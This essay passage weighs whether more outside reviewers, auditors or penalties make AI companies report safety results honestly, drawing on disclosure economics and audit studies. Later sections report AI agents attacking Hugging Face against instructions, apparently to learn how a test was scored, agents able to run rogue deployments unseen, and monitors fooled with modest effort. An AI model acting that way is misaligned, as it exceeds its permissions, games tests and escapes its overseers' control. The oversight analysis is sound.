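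Rivals can also make reviewers timid. An analyst who is wrong alone may lose their job, but is fairly safe if everyone else is wrong too. If competition makes analysts worry more about their careers, they may copy the consensus and ignore their own findings. Twenty reviewers might then provide only two or three independent opinions.

Sun, Wang and Wei (2017), in *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?*, used broker mergers to compare these explanations with Hong and Kacperczyk's. If competition mainly causes herding, forecasts should become more accurate when an analyst leaves, because the others feel freer to use their own information. If it mainly makes analysts work harder, forecasts should become less accurate, and investors should learn less from them. They found that the evidence fits the effort explanation better than herding or a wish to please managers.

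Their result supports the general claim that more reviewers help, but it makes the reason less certain. Some of the extra optimism might come from analysts who had stopped investigating and were relying more on what managers told them. This matters to anyone paying for reviews of safety reports, because rules on conflicts of interest would help with reviewers who flatter the company but wouldn't do much about reviewers who skim the report.

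Reviewers also have audiences to please. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, study what happens when readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant stories to suit them. Where readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant the same way, and competition makes them cheaper but no more accurate. Where readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards the extremes. A reader of all of them could still form a balanced view.

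This could happen with AI safety reports. One reviewer might write for people who expect a catastrophe and treat every missing test as a cover-up, while another writes for enthusiasts and calls every report thorough. A third reviewer in either camp wouldn't make anyone's account more accurate, and few people will read both sides.

How bad this gets depends on why readers prefer a source that agrees with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that if readers enjoy having their views confirmed, a slanted source won't lose any of them when a rival exposes its slant. If they choose the source because they think it is more accurate, it will. Newspapers in nineteenth-century America were openly partisan, and when the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal broke, Republican papers at first dismissed the charges, which were mostly against Republican congressmen. They eventually reported as many of the key facts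 as Democratic papers did, presumably because their readers were hearing the facts elsewhere.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news outlets that slant their reports towards what their customers believe in order to look reliable. In the model, competition between independently owned outlets and independent evidence about what is true can each reduce the slant. Readers of safety reports get some evidence of this kind, for instance when someone breaks a safeguard that a reviewer had praised. They get very little about the risk of catastrophe, so a reviewer who is far too alarmed or far too relaxed about it could keep a good reputation for years.

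Publishing more of the original evidence might restrain reviewers too. In *Do corporate disclosures constrain strategic analyst behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2023) examine this question for securities analysts. The reasoning is that an analyst who biases a forecast to please a company takes a bigger risk if investors can easily check it against the company's filings. If an AI company published its test logs, readers could similarly check whether a reviewer had exaggerated the report's faults or overlooked them.

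## The view that scrutiny makes companies say less

Publishing test logs would help readers check a reviewer's claims, but it would also give reviewers more to criticise. A company that expects criticism for whatever it publishes may publish less. More reviewers could therefore lead companies to publish shorter reports, or none.

Most research on this view concerns what companies say about their pollution. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) point out in *Greenwash* that activists are often angrier with a company that claims to be virtuous and falls short than with one that never made the claim. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, for example, activists gave BP a mock award for promoting its renewable energy without mentioning its oil exploration. Exxon, for years one of the loudest climate sceptics, attracted less attention.

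Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as selective disclosure about environmental or social performance. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

### Why exposure pushes companies in two directions

The company in Lyon and Maxwell's model has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise fails. A success is worth *u* to the company and a failure is worth *d*. Readers know *r*, so it measures how well they expect the company to do. The company has a probability θ of learning how each activity turned out before it decides what to publish, and readers can't see which outcomes it has learned. It can't lie, because readers can check whatever it publishes, but it can withhold outcomes it has learned. It wants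 readers to value it as highly as possible.

If the company publishes one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If the company is hiding a failure, the activist exposes it with probability α (the detection probability), and the company then incurs a penalty *P*. The expected penalty for hiding a failure is therefore αP, and the most the company could gain by hiding it is *u* − *d*. The ratio of the two is η = αP/(*u* − *d*).

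Most companies in the model have an easy choice. A company that knows only of successes publishes them, and one that knows only of failures keeps quiet. The activist leaves the quiet company alone because it hasn't claimed anything. The choice is harder for a company that knows of one success and one failure. It can publish both, only the success, or neither.

If η is zero, this company always publishes only the success. As η rises, selective disclosure becomes less common, because it is the only choice the activist punishes. If readers already expected little of the company, it publishes both results instead, since the success is a pleasant surprise and the failure does little harm. When they expected a lot, the success adds little and the failure hurts, so the company publishes neither. Lyon and Maxwell warn that activists may cause such well-regarded companies to "clam up".

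Once η reaches 1, no company discloses selectively. Companies with *r* below 1/(2 − θ) publish everything they know, and companies with *r* above that threshold publish nothing if they have a failure to report. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an AI company tests a model's safeguards against biological misuse and against cyberattacks. A safeguard that holds is worth 1 to the company and one that fails is worth 0, so *u* = 1 and *d* = 0. Let θ = 0.5 and *P* = 1. The company learns that the biological safeguard held and the cyber safeguard failed.

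Suppose also that each outside reviewer independently has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden failure. Lyon and Maxwell's model has only one activist, so independence is an added assumption. It is a generous one, because people who read the same public documents will often miss the same things. With *n* reviewers, the detection probability is α = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and η equals α because *P* and *u* − *d* are both 1.

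The first example is a company with *r* = 0.5. If it publishes both results, readers value it at 1 + 0 = 1. If readers expect companies like this to publish everything, they will assume that a company publishing only a success doesn't know the other result, and value it at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A company hiding a failure must subtract the expected penalty, α, from that value. It does better by publishing both results when 1.5 − α is less than 1, so α has to be above 0.5. Since α is 46.9% with six reviewers and 52.2% with seven, the company publishes everything once there are seven. If it published nothing, readers would value it at only 0.67, because many of the companies that publish nothing know of a failure.

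Now take a company with *r* = 0.9. Publishing both results is still worth 1, but silence is worth much more, because most silent companies of this type simply don't know their results. If readers expect a company with one success and one failure to keep quiet, these are the silent companies:

| What the silent company knows | Share of all companies with *r* = 0.9 | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
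| Neither result | 25% | 1.8 |
| One failure, other result unknown | 5% | 0.9 |
| One success and one failure | 4.5% | 1 |
| Two failures | 0.25% | 0 |

Their average value, weighted by these shares, is 1.55. Publishing only the success is worth 1.9 − α, so silence is better once α is above about 0.346. With four reviewers α is 0.344, just below this, and with five it is 0.41, so the company goes silent at five.

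With one reviewer, both companies publish only the success. In between, they sometimes do one thing and sometimes another. For example, suppose the company with *r* = 0.5 faces five reviewers. If readers expected it to publish everything, hiding the failure would be worth 1.5 − 0.41 = 1.09, so it would hide it. If readers expected it to hide failures, they would value a lone success at only 1.33, and hiding would be worth 0.92, so it would publish both. The only stable outcome is for it to hide the failure some of the time. Lyon and Maxwell's equations give these frequencies:

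| Reviewers | Detection probability | Company with *r* = 0.5 publishes both results | Company with *r* = 0.9 publishes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Never | Never |
| 2 | 19% | Never | 5% of the time |
| 3 | 27% | Never | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 9% | 99% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | Always |
| 6 | 47% | 87% | Always |
| 7 | 52% | Always | Always |

Otherwise, each company publishes only its success. Going from one reviewer to four stops the well-regarded company from publishing almost entirely and hardly affects the other company. Adding a few reviewers could therefore make reporting look worse before it improves.

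But the silence misleads readers less than hiding the failure does. With one reviewer, readers value the well-regarded company at 1.82 when it hides its failure, although it is worth 1. With five reviewers, it says nothing and readers value it at 1.55, which is still too high but closer. The silence is also rare, because only 4.5% of companies with *r* = 0.9 know of both a success and a failure. The others publish what they would have published without reviewers.

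In the model, the activist never punishes an innocent company. This is an important assumption in reviewers' favor, because some real critics do. If companies with nothing to hide also had to fear a campaign, some of them would say less too.

### Companies that understate good news

Some companies say less about their environmental record than they could. Researchers call it brownwashing when a company understates its achievements, and greenhushing when it deliberately says little about them. The two terms overlap a good deal.

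Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, measured understatement directly. They studied 54 American electric utilities that reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary government register between 1995 and 2003. The register let companies choose what to count. But the utilities also had to file certified records of the fuel they burned, so Kim and Lyon could calculate how each utility's emissions had actually changed. Many utilities overstated their cuts, many understated them, and many were close to the truth.

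Fear of critics doesn't seem to explain the understatement. Utilities understated more after deregulation, when they had to worry more about investors, and especially when profits were low. Kim and Lyon argue that the utilities were hiding costly environmental work from shareholders, and cite studies in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emission cuts.

Outside scrutiny seemed to reduce understatement. One measure of scrutiny was the number of members that the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had in a utility's state. Compared with having no members, an average membership cut the effect of low profits on understatement by about 29% and the effect of growth on overstatement by about 64%. The understatement result is statistically weaker, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if scrutiny made companies say less.

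The evidence on which utilities joined the register is more favourable to the view that scrutiny makes companies say less. Kim and Lyon report from their earlier work that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join. The utilities that joined claimed cuts even though their combined emissions rose, whereas those that stayed out did cut theirs. That looks a lot like cleaner companies saying less under pressure. But the utilities that stayed out were also more likely to be shrinking, which cuts emissions without any effort, and the public may not have lost much when a company declined to join such a misleading register.

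*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* looks for the same behaviour in 1,512 large listed companies worldwide from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on what it does internally, using 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has a policy on employee health and safety, and uses 24 more questions to score what the company tells outsiders. Disclosure rises with internal effort up to a point and then falls. The paper interprets the fall as the most active companies keeping quiet to protect their reputations.

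This evidence is weaker than it looks. When the study sorts companies into ten groups by internal effort, disclosure keeps rising through the top group, though more slowly. The fall appears only after the study adjusts for how much each company disclosed the year before. That makes the test closer to a measure of which companies added to their reporting, and companies that already answered yes to most of the 24 questions had little left to add. The study also fits a curve to the data, and without the adjustment the curve turns down at an internal-effort score of about 0.72 to 0.80. The average company scored 0.41, so most were far below that point.

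The study also finds that companies with no recent public controversies disclosed slightly less, and that their disclosure began to fall at lower levels of effort. It treats the absence of controversy as a sign of a high reputation, which would give a company more to fear from scrutiny. But a company might have no controversies because few people are watching it. In that case, the finding would mean that companies disclose less when they face less scrutiny.

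The study's theory is still useful because it allows for the unfair criticism that Lyon and Maxwell leave out. In it, a well-run company passes scrutiny only some of the time, and a badly run one passes less often. Suppose the well-run company passes 80% of the time and the badly run one 40%. If readers start out 50% sure that a company is well run, and it is, scrutiny raises their confidence to 58% on average. If they start out 95% sure, their confidence rises only to 95.2%. The well-run company gains on average despite the risk of unfair criticism, but when readers already trust it, the gain is too small to justify much publicity. So a trusted company might say little because it has no need to say more, even if it isn't afraid of critics.

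### Evidence that scrutiny makes polluters more open

Lyon and Maxwell's model also predicts that scrutiny will make poorly regarded companies say more, and the evidence for this is better. They cite a study of oil companies after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon had to describe the accident to its shareholders, but other large oil companies, which had nothing to do with the spill, also doubled the average space they gave environmental issues in their annual reports. A later study of five major environmental incidents found the same pattern, though longer reports aren't necessarily more honest.

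*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* comes closer to measuring honesty. It covers 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, and measures whether each one revealed its serious environmental impacts or mostly its minor ones. Marquis and Toffel explain the measure in a draft under the same title, using the example of a railway with 27 relevant pollutants. If the railway publishes figures for 22 of them (81%), but those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that revealed mainly its worst pollutants would have a negative score.

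In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) report that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. These companies have more to hide, but they also get more attention, which makes hiding things riskier, and the researchers report that this second effect was stronger. The difference between more and less damaging companies was largest in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, where companies were presumably more likely to get caught.

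The details in the draft make the role of scrutiny less clear. Companies in countries with more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties were no less selective overall. Each factor mattered only in combination with a company's own record. This is consistent with activists concentrating on the worst polluters, but it doesn't suggest that adding activists makes every company more honest. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version with a somewhat different sample, found that well-known companies were less selective only where civil society was watching.

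The measure may also explain some of the result. In industries that use a lot of energy, such as steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the damage. A steelmaker that publishes its greenhouse gas emissions therefore gets a low score for selective disclosure even if it publishes nothing else. Many large companies were starting to publish that figure in those years anyway. The researchers adjusted for industry and for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto climate treaty, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

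The measure has a worse flaw for studying silence, because a company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything. If activists frightened a company with a score of 0.30 into publishing nothing, its score would drop to zero, which would count as an improvement. Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the silent companies and got nearly identical results, so silence didn't produce the main finding. But an analysis that leaves out silent companies can't show how many of them stopped publishing because of scrutiny.

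There is fairly good evidence for Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that companies with a bad record become more open when people watch them. Support for their other prediction, that companies with a good record say less, comes mainly from the utilities that stayed out of the register and from the rather fragile greenhushing result.

### Why long reports attract more criticism

A long safety report gives critics more to work with than a short one. Anthropic's 212-page card for Fable 5.1 includes two virology scores just above the level that the company itself treats as notable, and anyone who wants to argue that the model is dangerous can quote them. When a company publishes no card, critics have no scores to quote and much less to write about. If outsiders judged companies by the number of faults they found, the most open company would probably come out worst.

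In Lyon and Maxwell's model, this doesn't happen because the activist punishes only concealment. Suppose critics also attack failures that a company reports honestly. In the worked example with seven reviewers, the company with *r* = 0.5 published everything because that was worth 1. Publishing only the success was worth at most 0.98 after the expected penalty. If criticism of the failure lowered the value of publishing everything by more than about 0.02, the company would start hiding the failure some of the time, and above about 0.19 it would always hide it. With twenty reviewers, hiding is worth at most 0.62 and silence at least 0.67, so criticism that lowered the value of publishing everything by more than a third of a point would make the company go silent. Attacking what a company has admitted can therefore push even a poorly regarded company back to selective disclosure, or into silence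 if there are many reviewers. Reviewers who want fuller reports should be much harder on a result that a company hid than on a bad result that it published.

A company can also say less without going completely silent, by dropping one chapter or replacing a score with a sentence saying that its AI showed "some" ability. A vague sentence is harder to attack than a number, though the theoretical model doesn't cover vagueness because it includes only facts that readers can check.

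The model also helps predict where companies will stay silent. Readers who follow AI safety already assume that determined experts can break a new AI model's safeguards, so admitting that some did does a company little harm. Companies have more reason to stay silent where readers assume that all is well. If people take for granted that a popular chatbot handles children safely, a good result will barely change their minds, but a bad one could cause a scandal. Reviewers might find more by asking about topics that everyone considers settled.

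Silence also works better for some companies than for others. Readers know that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so if one of them left out such a test, people would suspect a bad result. A small developer can more plausibly have run no tests. Scrutiny is therefore more likely to silence small developers than the companies that already publish hundreds of pages. (Whether the leading companies have in fact cut their reports after criticism is a matter of record, which a later section examines.)

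### When silence stops being an option

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* recommends stricter mandatory disclosure for this reason, but a duty to publish a report isn't enough if the company can choose what goes in it. With five reviewers, the company with *r* = 0.9 went silent because publishing only its success was too risky. If it has to publish something, it goes back to publishing only the success, which is worth at least 1.4 after the expected penalty, compared with 1 for publishing both results.

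That company will publish everything only if the expected penalty exceeds 0.9. This takes 22 reviewers if the penalty is 1, or a penalty of about 2.2 if there are five reviewers. So a duty to publish increases the need for strong reviewers, because it stops companies from staying silent but doesn't make hidden failures easier to find.

A stricter rule would require companies to publish the result of every test they ran. Leaving out a bad result would itself break the rule, and how well that deters companies would depend on the legal penalty. But a company could still avoid publishing a bad result by not running the test, so the rule would also have to specify which tests to run.

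Companies also stop choosing silence when readers are nearly certain that they know their own results. Lyon and Maxwell show that as θ approaches 1, a company with one success and one failure ends up publishing both. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the value of *r* above which companies prefer silence rises from 0.67 to 0.91, so the company with *r* = 0.9 no longer chooses it. With fewer than 22 reviewers, that company still hides its failure some of the time. A standard set of tests that every company is known to have run would raise θ, and so would an outsider who can confirm that the tests took place.

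In the model, a company gains nothing from being known to measure its own performance, because that makes its silence look worse. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Delmas, who found that many American companies avoided a well-known environmental management standard because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An AI company could similarly decide that skipping a safety test is less risky for it than running one, and skipping becomes more attractive the more reviewers it expects.

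Reviewers can put pressure on silent companies without any new law. The activist in the model ignores these companies, but real critics can treat a missing report as a failing, as Fortune did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a company that has made no promises is harder to embarrass than one that has broken them, so companies may avoid making any.

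## The view that access and independence matter more than numbers

Some people think AI companies need auditors more than they need extra readers. Anyone can notice a missing model card. But if a company publishes a card and leaves out a bad result that exists only in its internal records, public readers have almost no way of finding it, however many of them there are.

Suppose a company has withheld 12 bad results. Four of them left traces in public, such as a test that appeared in the last system card and is missing from the new one. The other eight exist only in internal records. Each public reader has a 10% chance of spotting each of the four, independently of the other readers, and an auditor with access has a 50% chance of finding each of the 12:

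| Reviewers | Withheld results found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 public reader | 0.4 |
| 5 public readers | 1.6 |
| 20 public readers | 3.5 |
| 100 public readers | 4.0 |
| 1 auditor with access | 6 |
| 2 auditors with access | 9 |

The percentages are invented, but public readers can't find more than four results whatever percentages we choose. The number of auditors still matters, since a second one adds three results. All this assumes that reviewers publish what they find, so people who hold this view want auditors to be independent as well.

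### What auditors would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies whose AI is no more than about a year behind the best. Auditors would verify each company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

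Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, because a correct audit of one model can still mislead. An auditor might show that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but never examine an internal research model with much wider permissions. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models, and to attach conditions to their conclusions so that the conclusions lapse when the system changes.

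Since no audit can check everything, the proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
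| 3 | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for catching selective disclosure. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and compare its policies with what staff did, so they can catch a company that published only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. So the best practice they could point to at the start of 2026 was too shallow to rule out cherry-picking. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and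 levels 3 and 4 no earlier than 2027.

Their safeguards for independence draw on failures in other industries. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, a problem that would be hard to avoid in AI because there are only a few large companies to audit. They would make auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and at level 3 someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, like the body that oversees American accounting firms.

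Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources, though not to dismiss the proposal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

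Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

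The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, in which each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

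Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts.

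Each plant had one auditor under both the old system and the new, so the improvement did not come from adding auditors. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it did not come simply from finding more honest people.

The trial can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment, and back-checks alone would do little if lenient auditors still got more business. The researchers have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped further in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment.

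People who favour more reviewers could also attribute some of the improvement to extra scrutiny, because the colleges back-checked a fifth of the readings. However, the colleges were checking the auditors rather than acting as additional independent critics. The trial shows that better incentives, with some checking, can greatly improve a single reviewer, but it doesn't compare that with hiring four more reviewers under the old system.

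It is also much easier to repeat a pollution reading than to check a judgement like Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing the company's researchers. And plant owners had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest audits would probably have changed less if nobody had been ready to act on the results.

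### What reviewers have learned from the inside

METR has so far done much of the outside review that involves access to AI companies. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used those models. None of the four could veto the report. According to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR also prepared a private report for each company.

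METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarises the conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. According to the report, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Public readers could hardly have reached either conclusion, because both depend on models that the companies had not released and on how well staff were watching them.

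The access also let METR test safeguards. Its researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors on the company's AI agents with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would an AI's reasoning. A company writing about its own monitors could easily publish only the second, reassuring part.

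Even so, METR had to take some of the companies' claims on trust. It thought monitoring would work partly because the most capable models reason in words that a monitor can read. That argument is weaker if a company has trained its model's reasoning to look readable, and METR relied on the companies' statements about whether they had done this.

An incident in July 2026 allows a more direct comparison between a company's account and an outsider's. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's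 models for the analysis.

According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report covered the whole incident and included the embarrassing admission that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. METR's 91-page report covered one week in July in much more depth. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, when people had previously thought it was one or two. METR also corrected a common account that the agents were after the test's answers. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored.

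Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR didn't print them either, but it reported that OpenAI had told the agents to use only one permitted method and warned them that other methods would fail. This matters for judging how far the agents disobeyed, and readers of OpenAI's account alone would not have known it.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it everything relevant. OpenAI first provided about 285 records of what individual agents did and thought, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, for a total of about 1,300. METR then took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its files accounted for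 well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check comes close to measuring completeness directly, which public readers can almost never do.

The investigation had narrow terms. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated and whether the incident was part of a pattern. METR couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems for itself. It had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and they ran on one of the two models that took part in the attack. Nor did METR audit OpenAI's own account, which it hadn't seen before publication. (METR has also reviewed individual safety reports, and a later section looks at whether companies changed them as a result.)

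### Assessors who stay

A six-day visit after an incident comes too late to prevent it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with access like that of employees who do similar work. They point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have inspectors on site.

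The evaluators would start with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. They would be able to talk to staff, sit in on meetings and follow up on anything odd. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason. This access seems more useful than a fixed list of documents, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for until somebody mentions it.

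The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether anything it removed affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, if the board did nothing, to a government body. The company would also have to publish its response to each report.

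Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of this kind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised outside evaluators similar access. These promises have some value because they come from the people who would grant the access, but neither settles who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish.

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators on site will overhear secrets unrelated to safety, and that answering their questions will take engineers away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site and appointing a staff member to handle their requests. Banks manage with similar arrangements, although bank examiners have legal powers that evaluators invited by a company lack.

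### When a company says no

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model was Mythos 5.1, and this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute is one of the most experienced reviewers of this kind, but it could not require Anthropic to give it access. Public readers have a real advantage, because a blogger needs nobody's permission to read a system card.

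Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence. This resembles Grossman and Milgrom's argument about silence, and likewise depends on whether the refusal is evidence about the model.

We may not have learned much from Anthropic's refusal to give the British testers early access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that Anthropic had declined for a second time within a month and that OpenAI might withhold its models too. The same day, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. If two companies refuse because their government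 asked them to, readers can't infer that either has a bad result to hide. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that by 12 October the British AI minister was saying the institute would keep its early access.

Assuming the worst about what a company withholds probably works better once an audit is under way. If the company shares 19 sets of test logs and refuses to share the twentieth, an auditor has good reason to be suspicious and can say so in the published report.

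Another reply is to make outside evaluation mandatory. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues from METR's findings that Congress should do this. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A mandate prevents companies from refusing an audit, but Gujarat's audit was mandatory too, and plants still got false reports from auditors they had hired themselves. A law that requires an audit but lets the company pick the auditor could easily produce clean reports that mean very little.

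Companies can also limit access by choosing which incidents outsiders investigate. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all cases of serious misbehaviour by AI agents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A complete log would help even if outsiders investigated only a few entries, because they could see which incidents the company had decided to handle alone.

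### Reviewers who hope to be invited back

METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access. In a footnote to its report on the OpenAI incident, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers are this candid about the pressure on them, and the admission makes METR more believable, but it also confirms that the pressure affected what METR wrote.

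Evaluators embedded in an AI company could become less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The auditors they studied in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator would see the engineers every day and might hope to work for the company eventually.

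The trial in Gujarat is somewhat reassuring, because ordinary commercial auditors became much more truthful once the plants could no longer choose, pay or dismiss them. An AI version would need an outside body to assign evaluators, a central pool of money to pay them, and a reasonable number of evaluators to choose from. The researchers in Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw on, and more volunteered than the trial needed. If only two or three organisations can do the work, assigning them at random changes little, and a company that falls out with one of them has removed a large share of its potential critics. Independence therefore depends partly on how many evaluators could do the job, rather than how many examine the same company at once.

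### Who checks the auditor

Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let it publish 30. OpenAI could also redact any other non-public information. METR says at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, but this assurance is useful only to readers who already trust METR.

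Some secrecy is unavoidable, since the full details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Supporters of auditing reply that a confidential check is better than none, and that an accrediting body could read the unredacted reports and punish careless auditors. This helps if the accrediting body is competent and independent, which is hard to guarantee in a field where most experts know each other.

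Public readers can do some of the checking. Forlini never had access to OpenAI's records, but could still compare OpenAI's account with the one Hugging Face had published a month earlier and point out that only Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems. When an auditor also publishes, outsiders have another account to compare.

The back-checks in Gujarat are probably the best model for evidence that has to stay confidential. A second evaluator could get the same internal records, repeat a random fifth of the first evaluator's checks and publish how often the two agreed. Companies might not welcome a second team, but it could finish much faster than the first.

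## The view that only legal penalties make companies honest

Suppose a company gains 20 million in sales by hiding a bad test result, and exposure would cost it 2 million in lost customers. It will hide the result even if it is certain to get caught. Extra reviewers raise only the chance of detection, so Lyon and Maxwell's ratio η can't rise above 2/20, or 0.1, however many reviewers the company has. People who think that only legal penalties make companies honest believe most AI companies are in roughly this position.

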